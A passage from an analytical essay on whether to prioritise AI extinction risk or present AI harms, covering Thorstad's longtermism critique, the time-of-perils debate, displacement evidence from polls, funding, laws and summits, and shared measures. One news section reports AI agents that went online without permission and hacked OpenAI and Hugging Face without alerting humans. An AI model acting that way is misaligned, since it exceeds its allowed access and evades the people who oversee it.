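Thorstad finds three mistakes in earlier calculations. One is treating a cut in the total risk over a very long period as a cut in this century's risk. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the risk in each century would have to be below two in a million. Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction in risk could therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, made mostly by people not yet born.

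Another mistake is to ignore the dangers that remain. By one estimate, a $250 billion biosecurity programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If humanity also faces a total risk of 20% in every century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Similarly, preventing an AI catastrophe is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards.

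The third mistake is to assume that people will fill all the space available. If world fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, according to a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that Thorstad uses. With 30 billion future lives, the $100 saves about 0.03 lives, roughly as many as it would if spent on bed nets. Projecting population over two thousand years is a bold extrapolation, and digital minds could multiply much faster than people. But anyone who relies on digital minds for the larger numbers also has to argue that they are likely to exist and that their lives matter.

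### The time of perils

The simplest way to restore an enormous value is to suppose that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. If the danger lasts N centuries, including this one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V(safe)

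The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, and it cannot exceed v. In the second term, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N − 1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. V(safe) is the expected value of the safe period that follows. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

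| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The cut is worth far more than 0.1v only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting both. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how this would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology drives the risk more than consumption does, and that countries tend to leave others to pay for global safety.

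Thorstad sets aside in a footnote the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, which is a large omission for anyone comparing AI risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply posted online, argues that some dangers, such as nuclear war, persist, while others come with a transition. Superintelligence might kill everyone when it first appears, but if humanity survives that moment, the danger may not return. A benevolent system might also suppress the other threats. The reply gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which its author admits is a subjective judgement.

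It is plausible that AI is a one-off danger, but that would not by itself make the future astronomically valuable. Suppose the AI danger disappears after this century, but Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics remains in every later one. The future after this century is then worth about 32 centuries, which is far more than four. For it to be worth millions, AI would also have to nearly eliminate the other dangers.

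The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the hypothesis need not be probable. In the table's most favourable case, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 160v, so even a 1% chance of that case contributes 1.6v, sixteen times the value in the simple model. Thorstad granted in an online exchange that, on many assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would make reducing the risk astronomically valuable.

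But Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that people should not assign such probabilities without evidence. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis combines three claims, that risk is 10% to 20% this century, that it falls by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and that it then stays low for a million years or more. For comparison, he imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and gives it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yetter-Chappell replies that the time of perils is far more credible than that, and that Thorstad's published paper called the case for it inconclusive, not negligible.

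Yetter-Chappell is right that an inconclusive case can still matter a great deal when the stakes are this high. Thorstad is also right that 1% has to be argued for, not assumed. However, a constant risk of 20% per century is a bold forecast too, because it gives humanity only about a one-in-nine chance of surviving ten centuries. Better forecasts can't settle how much to stake on a very small probability.

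### Duties that do not depend on size

Someone can accept the longtermists' figures and still put present harm first. A company that sells biased hiring software harms the applicants the software unfairly rejects, while a donor who gives nothing to safety research only fails to help. Many people think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. On that view, the company can't justify the bias by giving its profits to safety research, even if the donation does more good than the software does harm.

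Greaves and MacAskill accept that some acts, perhaps including torture, may always be wrong. They argue that when the stakes are very high, people should choose an option close to the best unless it breaks a serious prohibition or demands a great personal sacrifice. Choosing one charity over another usually does neither. This seems right for a donor, but it doesn't excuse a company or a police force whose own software is doing the harm. Thorstad adds that the argument holds only if work for the far future is much better than the alternatives, not just slightly better, so each correction to the figures weakens it.

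The duty not to harm also applies to extinction risk. People alive now have a claim against AI companies not to be killed by the systems they build. If Evan Hubinger's estimate is right, developers are exposing everyone to a more than 10% chance of death within a decade. A critic could reply that people impose small risks on each other all the time, for example by driving, and that a risk is not yet a harm. That reply is much more convincing at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% than at 10%. Either way, a strict duty not to harm doesn't give present harm priority over extinction risk, because it applies to whoever is causing either one.

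Redress is a stronger reason to prioritise present harm. A company that profits from workers' trauma, or from data it had no right to take, owes something to those particular people. It can't meet this obligation by funding bed nets or safety research, just as a driver who injures a cyclist can't compensate somebody else instead. Thorstad's list of objections to longtermism includes the view that reparative duties take precedence over helping future people, and he cites Chiara Cordelli's work on how such duties limit philanthropy.

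These debts bind only those who caused the harm or profited from it, so they don't settle what an uninvolved donor should fund. No one could pay compensation after extinction, so whatever developers owe people for putting their lives at risk has to come beforehand, through precautions.

Giving priority to worse-off people affects the comparison differently, because it changes how much each benefit counts. The applicants' losses would have to count about 19 times as much for the housing programme's 500 lives to match the safety programme's 9,600. That is conceivable if the applicants are very poor, but people who die young in a catastrophe are also badly off, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that priority for the worse off leaves their own case largely intact. A factor of 19 would also make little difference if the longtermist figures really ran to millions of lives.

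### Many small claims against one grave claim

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped by fallen equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Most people think the station should rescue him, however many viewers there are. Scanlon's theory, *contractualism*, holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. It compares individuals' objections one at a time, and no single viewer has an objection as strong as the technician's.

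*Limited aggregation*, which Alex Voorhoeve defends, is less strict. Claims can add up if each is strong enough to compete with the most serious claim on the other side. A large number of people facing paralysis might outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches could.

Comparing individual people's claims can count against work on extinction risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on this work raises each living person's chance of survival by one in 100,000. Some philosophers, including Frick, measure a person's claim to help by how much the help would improve that person's prospects, and on that measure living people's claims to this work are very weak. A particular future person's claim is weaker still, since that person may never exist. If the same money could free people whom the police have wrongly detained after faulty facial recognition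 matches, the detainees' claims would come first, even though the safety work might save tens of thousands of lives in expectation.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also rule out obligations that most people accept. A Briton who enlisted in the Second World War made very little difference to any other particular person's prospects, as does someone who votes or cuts their carbon emissions. Yet at least some of these people were doing what they ought to do. In a footnote, they concede that the comparison is incomplete, because none of these people gave up the chance to save many identified lives. Limited aggregation matters most in choices that involve giving up that chance.

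But much work on present harm is in the same position as safety research. A fraud filter slightly lowers the risk of losing money for each of millions of customers, and nobody knows in advance whom it will help. The objection therefore favours helping identified victims over prevention of any kind. It is also weaker if people's claims depend on what finally happens to them, because anyone who dies in an AI catastrophe suffers as grave a loss as anyone else, however small their risk seemed beforehand.

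The size of the risk matters even when people judge each person's claim in advance, by how much an action would improve that person's chances. If the chance of extinction is 10%, a treaty that halves it raises everyone's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. That gives each person a serious claim, and limited aggregation may allow 8 billion such claims to be added up. If the chance is 0.12%, halving it raises each person's chance of survival by only 0.06 points. Even people who reject adding up small claims therefore need to know how likely extinction is and how much a given policy would reduce that likelihood.

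### Which side each premise favours

| Premise | Side it favours |
|---|---|
| Future lives count as much as present ones | Extinction risk, by a huge margin only if later risk is very low |
| Benefits count less the later they come | Present harm, compared with the longtermist argument |
| Failing to create people wrongs nobody | Neither; the deaths of living people still count |
| Extinction risk stays high in every century | Present harm, compared with the longtermist argument |
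| Risk soon falls and stays very low | Extinction risk |
| Duties not to harm outweigh duties to help | Neither; they bind whoever causes either danger |
| Those who profit from harm owe redress | Present harm, for those who owe it |
| Worse-off people have stronger claims | Usually present harm, but by a limited factor |
| Small claims can't add up to outweigh a grave one | Present harm with identified victims, unless each person's risk of death is large |

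## Whether attention to extinction risk takes effort from present harms

The premises in that table bear on which danger should come first, but many critics of extinction warnings make a complaint that doesn't depend on any of them. They say that talk of extinction leaves less attention, money and political will for the people AI already hurts. If they are right, the two sides compete for these resources even where their claims about the dangers are compatible.

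Displacement means that attention to one risk causes another to lose attention or resources it would otherwise have had. This can happen even when attention and resources are growing for both. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to work on present harm one year and $12 million two years later, but would have given $15 million if extinction had not been in the news. Its funding for present harm has grown by $2 million, but is $3 million lower than it would have been. Nobody can observe the $15 million, so any test for displacement has to estimate it.

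"Distraction" is a stronger word than "displacement" because it implies that the attention went to something less deserving. People who think AI may kill everyone within a decade can admit that their warnings take newspaper space from coverage of biased hiring software and still deny that the warnings are a distraction. Evidence of displacement therefore cannot show by itself that the warnings are a mistake.

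### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the complaint into an argument with explicit premises. They assembled it from editorials, blog posts and interviews, including the *Nature* editorial of 2023, and do not attribute every step to any one critic. Their first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

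- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public debate about AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist later.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

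Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear of existential risk. Executives have a prominent voice in AI policy, but they also had one in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played down the dangers.

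Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google took the image generator of its Gemini model offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which the company's head called "unacceptable". Companies have to respond to present problems like this one to protect their brands. Politicians have also addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes.

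They conclude that claims of distraction are largely unsupported, but allow that some distraction may occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Their version of the argument is easier to refute than the complaint behind it, because it needs all four effects and disproving any one is enough to block it. A critic needs only one way that present harms lose out, and that way may not be among the four. For example, an editor might run a story about extinction in place of one about welfare software. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because a tobacco company that admits its product is dangerous loses customers, while an AI company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power.

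Richards and colleagues, the AI researchers who doubted that extinction was a global priority, suggested a more general mechanism. Institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a loud warning can focus everyone on one topic. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which topics would lose attention. Extinction risk might displace AI bias, climate change or something unrelated to harm, such as football. It might also draw attention to AI as a whole, including bias. The effect could differ between public worry, news coverage, research funding and lawmaking.

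### Public worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint with three online experiments. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

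Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column of the table gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large.

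| Effect of reading about extinction on | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
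| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these results suggests that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter somewhat less. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and in which each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants consistently considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

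In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. This claim is more cautious than the article's title. Reading five headlines once cannot reproduce the effect of months of news. A rating scale also lets people give every danger a high score, whereas a budget forces them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two experiments, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

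The idea that one fear might displace another predates the dispute about AI. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one threat leaves less for others. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues tested whether concern about COVID-19 reduced concern about climate change, using surveys, tweets and news from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that attention to threats may be finite, but that there is little evidence that worry is.

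British data fit the same pattern. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished, and their sample considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. But the team also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that tweets about climate change had become less frequent, according to the British Psychological Society.

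Other findings are mixed. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review studies in which recessions seemed to reduce concern about climate change in Britain and the United States. In one experiment, mentioning the pandemic or Russian aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policy. Their own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023 found the opposite relationship. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. A single survey cannot show that the war caused the difference, since some people may be more inclined to worry about everything.

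Extinction risk and discrimination by software both involve AI, so worry about one is more likely to spread to the other than to replace it. The experiments and the climate studies make it unlikely that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms by using up a fixed supply of worry. They are less reassuring about attention, because front pages and legislative calendars have limited room however worried people are.

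### News coverage

The best recent case that attention to extinction risk displaces attention to present harms concerns news coverage. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents went online without permission. Swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack both OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without alerting any human.

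The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that these hacks produced a smattering of headlines, orders of magnitude less coverage than Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Unlike the hacks, Coxon's warning was about harm that had not yet happened. He posted it on a Tuesday, and by Wednesday night, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* recounts, he was on CNN and Geoffrey Hinton was discussing human extinction on the BBC.

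Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by distinguishing concern, the worry people express when asked about AI, from salience, how much AI matters to them compared with everything else. Concern about AI is high, but in Gallup's polls only about half a percent of Americans name AI, or advancing technology generally, as the most important issue. A story about AI therefore needs something visceral to get attention. Hacks are in the news every day, and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction would kill everyone.

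In 2025 Narayanan said publicly that he had been wrong to claim that attention to extinction risk distracts from present harms, whether in individual opinions or in political coalitions. He and Kapoor also agree with people concerned about extinction risk that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes such as pandemics. But they complain that the media put extinction ahead of better-grounded dangers, and they doubt that more urgent warnings lead to better policy.

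Their example is weak evidence of displacement, however, because reporters had mostly passed over the hacks before Coxon posted anything, so his warning cannot have taken that coverage away. It may even have helped the hacks get noticed. Texas Public Radio brought them up when explaining the dispute over Coxon, as did TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* and a Reuters story about a poll. The hacks are also a poor example of present harm, since agents acting outside human control are what the extinction-risk side fears. The comparison does support the claim that news coverage favours a frightening forecast over a documented incident.

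Stories about fraud or discrimination might still have lost space in September. A proper test would compare the number of such stories with what earlier trends predicted. Polls are a rough substitute, since a large loss of coverage might eventually reduce public concern. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, cites the pollster David Shor's finding that the salience of AI grew as much in one week as in the previous year. In the same polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within ten years. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported continuing concern about jobs that month.

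Even after this jump, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's list, about level with crime. This is compatible with Gallup's figure of half a percent, because an issue can rank in the middle of a long list and still be almost nobody's first choice.

General opinion changed little. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 respondents, the three-point rise could be chance. Over a longer period, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern about AI ending humanity rose among American liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives. These polls show more fear of extinction, but no accompanying fall in concern about jobs.

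News coverage can also sideline people who study present harms. Ball quotes Emily Bender's complaint that news programmes treat insiders with credulity and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". A researcher who studies discrimination might be asked on television only whether she believes AI could cause extinction, and never get to describe her findings. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that both the alarm and the debunking overshadow careful analysis of the risks. Losing that analysis would also hurt work on extinction risk, which needs people to examine how an AI system could escape control.

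### Research effort and money

Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on funding from Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the extinction-risk side. In 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, Grunewald checked whether organisations concerned with present harm had lost money or public interest. They apparently had not. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and another $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The foundation's support for DAIR, which had published the reply to the pause letter, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

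Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. We also can't tell from the amounts what the foundations would have given without the warnings. ChatGPT was drawing attention to every AI topic at the time, which could have raised funding for work on present harms even if the extinction warnings were limiting it.

Grunewald tried to remove this common cause from Google search data by estimating how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics after allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method works only if nothing besides general interest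 in AI affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and Grunewald considered the result weak evidence.

Later funding also points to growth. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give people more say over how AI affects their work, culture and democracy. Much of the money for extinction-risk research comes from other donors, such as Open Philanthropy, so funding for one cause is less likely to be taken directly from the other. Krakovna described the same separation between funders in 2018.

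Research on extinction risk and research on present harms could compete more for people than for grants. A computer science student can often use the same skills to study bias in a model or to study whether it deceives its users, but has to choose one for a thesis. If extinction warnings lead the student to study deception, present-harm research loses a person even though no foundation has cut its budget, and grant totals would not show the loss.

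### Laws

California is a useful place to look for displacement in law-making, because its legislature passed bills of both kinds within about a year.

| Bill | Main concern | What Governor Newsom did |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophes caused by the largest models | Vetoed it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Openness about catastrophic risk from the largest models | Signed it |
| SB 243 (2025) | Chatbot companions that encourage self-harm or mislead children | Signed it |
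| AB 1064 (2025) | Children's access to chatbot companions | Vetoed it |

Each concern produced one law and one veto. Three legislators wrote the four bills, so work on one need not have delayed another. The objections were similar. Newsom said that SB 1047 could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #138 Part 2* that the industry group TechNet ran advertisements warning that AB 1064 would "slam the brakes" on innovation. TechNet and another group, the Chamber of Progress, each spent nearly $200,000 lobbying the legislature in the first half of 2025 on these chatbot bills and many others. Mowshowitz calls these small sums for a supposedly major campaign. Still, the bills on catastrophe and the bills on children shared an opponent.

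Events in Washington are harder to reconcile with the claim that attention to extinction risk takes effort from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite Biden's executive order as evidence that politicians were dealing with present harm, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The revocation ended both the order's instructions on discrimination and its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report safety tests to the government.

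By the end of that year, Trump's advisers were also using the word "distraction". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, calling imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful". His complaint resembles the one from AI ethics, but he belonged to an administration that wanted faster development and less regulation, so discrediting warnings of extinction would not have won his support for stricter rules on hiring software.

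Federal attention later returned to the most capable models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme to evaluate them. It also calls the draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the most serious AI safety bill yet. Coxon's resignation then made politicians more willing to listen. Nate Soares, who leads an institute that warns of extinction, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In an account relayed by Mowshowitz, Soares says he arranged a meeting with one representative and at least six turned up with urgent questions.

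Time that a representative spends with Soares cannot go to tenants' complaints about screening software. But the representative might otherwise have spent it on something unrelated to AI. By late September, little federal action had followed on any AI danger, and there was not yet a law on extinction risk that could have taken the place of one on discrimination.

### The British institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, loss of control, and effects on society, including bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities would be serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

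The institute kept working on some present harms as well as on catastrophes. It dropped one present harm, which can look like displacement, but it also gained a new team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, with the Home Office. The harms it kept were those within a security ministry's remit. The government justified the change on grounds of national security and economic growth, and did not argue that extinction mattered more than discrimination.

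Research on loss of control survived the change, so people worried about extinction fared better than people worried about bias. The government's motive makes little difference to someone whom a biased system has turned down for a job. But without the extinction warnings of 2023, Britain might never have founded the institute, and then there would have been no bias testing to abandon.

### The international summits

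The first global AI summit is better evidence for the critics. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise the wider risks to society, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better.

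Swoboda and colleagues defend this division by noting that climate summits focus on global warming and leave aside habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison is only partly convincing, because present harms from AI often cross borders too. A company in one country can sell screening software in fifty others, or hire workers abroad to filter violent material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the extinction debate nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes what AI may do to the global South.

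If attention to extinction risk had been crowding out present harms at Bletchley, present harms should have gained attention at later summits, as extinction became less prominent. The summit's name changed from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Paris summit did give more space to work and the public interest, but the Carnegie Endowment describes an overall shift from existential risk and the safety of the most advanced systems to economic opportunity.

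Safety remained on the agenda. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a session in New Delhi at which the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke about it. But growth seems to have filled most of the space on the agenda that extinction risk lost.

Other government bodies had similar preferences. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force reports being one of four members out of thirty who focused on safety, while the rest were there to discuss growth. TechCentral.ie describes how the United States promoted a hands-off approach to regulation, called the "Carolina Principles", at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina shortly before Coxon resigned. These examples suggest that extinction risk and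 present harm both lost more attention to economic growth than to each other, though they do not prove that extinction risk took none from present harm.

### Displacement in the other direction

Attention to present harm could also take effort from extinction risk, and politicians have sometimes recommended that shift. A House of Lords committee said that exaggerated apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophe. One of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 was that smaller, specialised models might be as disruptive as the largest ones, or more so. That is a reason to broaden the bill, but the immediate effect of the veto was to leave California without the bill's rules on catastrophic risk.

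Campaigners have a practical reason to put extinction second. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. According to the essay, PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, held in London in February 2026. An organisation that wants large crowds might therefore talk mainly about jobs or children, even if its founders care most about extinction.

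The trial was about recruiting the public, and a message that doesn't draw a crowd can still persuade a minister or produce a week of headlines, as Coxon's did. But the trial makes it credible that concern about present harms could displace concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were also more worried about immediate harms from the start, so if public concern were limited, extinction would be more likely to lose attention. Their article tested only how headlines about extinction affected concern about immediate harms, not the opposite effect.

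The British institute may also be an example of this. The government's promise to stay away from bias and freedom of speech implied that these subjects had become a political liability. If ministers had come to associate "safety" with disputes over what chatbots may say, that could have endangered the institute's work on loss of control too. The new name protected that work but harmed the work on bias.

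Some competition would remain even if attention were unlimited. Swoboda and colleagues mention cleaning training data to remove bias and toxic content, which might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. An engineer who spends a month on it has a month less for measures that would help prevent one.

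## Measures that reduce both kinds of risk, and measures that conflict

Some work addresses both present harm and extinction risk, so an engineer doesn't have to choose between them. If companies have to report serious failures of their AI systems, the authorities learn about breaches that hurt people now and about systems that act outside human control. People can support that rule whichever risk they put first.

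### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Baum proposed in 2018 that presentists and futurists look for measures that reduce both kinds of risk and stop arguing about which AI deserves attention. People can take an action that both views support without settling the argument. Baum thought a more important division was between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake.

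He wanted concern for society to become normal among AI researchers, and hoped the habit would last until AI that is now far off arrived. He also recommended technical research that applies to any AI system, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm. He expected officials who regulate today's systems to gain skills they would need to regulate later ones. He thought emphasising near-term AI would often be worthwhile, because researchers and governments were already interested in it.

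A shared measure doesn't always make a ranking unnecessary, because it may compete with specialised ones. Suppose a reporting scheme does 6 units of good against each danger. Two other programmes cost the same, but each does 10 units against one danger and none against the other. Someone who gives extinction risk more than 60% of the total weight should fund the programme against it, and someone who gives it less than 40% should fund the one against present harm. Only people in between should choose the reporting scheme. Nobody needs a ranking if the shared measure does at least as well against each danger as any alternative, or if it costs almost nothing.

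Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggested a way for the two sides to cooperate even if they never agree about values. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas credit them with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

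One of their examples is a law against using AI to manipulate citizens covertly. People concerned with the present can support it because companies and governments already steer behaviour this way, and those concerned with the distant future can support it because one generation might use such tools to impose its values on all later ones. Similarly, the pause letter and its critics both supported watermarks in 2023.

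Stix and Maas also acknowledge the drawbacks. An agreement can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The two sides may also agree only on an empty phrase such as "responsible AI development", so Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on something concrete, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests.

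### How present harms could lead to collapse

The two sides would have much more in common if present harms could grow into an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways such a catastrophe could happen. In the *decisive* kind, a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or its prospects. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

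Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040. The table traces the scenario from existing harms to collapse and separates what evidence supports from what is imagined or argued.

| Step | Evidence | Imagined or argued |
|---|---|---|
| Fake media and personalised propaganda spread | Convincing fakes already exist | Rational public debate becomes nearly impossible |
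| Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure | AI-assisted attacks are increasing | The attacks become a threat to national security |
| Surveillance erodes trust and free speech | Spyware scandals in Greece and Poland; studies of self-censorship | Nearly all governments adopt mass surveillance |
| Automation destabilises the economy | Economists disagree about the effects on jobs | Nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs disappear |
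| A cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, and markets crash | Local failures can spread through power grids and markets | An attack succeeds on this scale |
| Distrust hampers repairs, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts become larger wars | COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis can spread | Each failure makes the next one worse |
| Civilisation collapses for good | None | Recovery is impossible |

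Most of the evidence is about the separate harms, but the catastrophe depends on how they combine. Kasirzadeh leaves testing those interactions with historical data, experiments and simulations to later research.

To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic disrupted economies everywhere, but they went on functioning, so it is stronger evidence that crises can spread than that they cause permanent damage. The scenario also ends in collapse, not necessarily extinction, so it supports concern about existential risk more directly than concern about extinction.

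If present harms could plausibly lead to the collapse of civilisation, some work against them also reduces existential risk. This applies to protecting power grids, but much less clearly to fixing software that wrongly rejects rental applicants. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Someone who valued work on present harm only as protection against collapse might do nothing for those applicants, who have a claim to fair treatment whether or not civilisation is at stake.

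### Two cases from 2026

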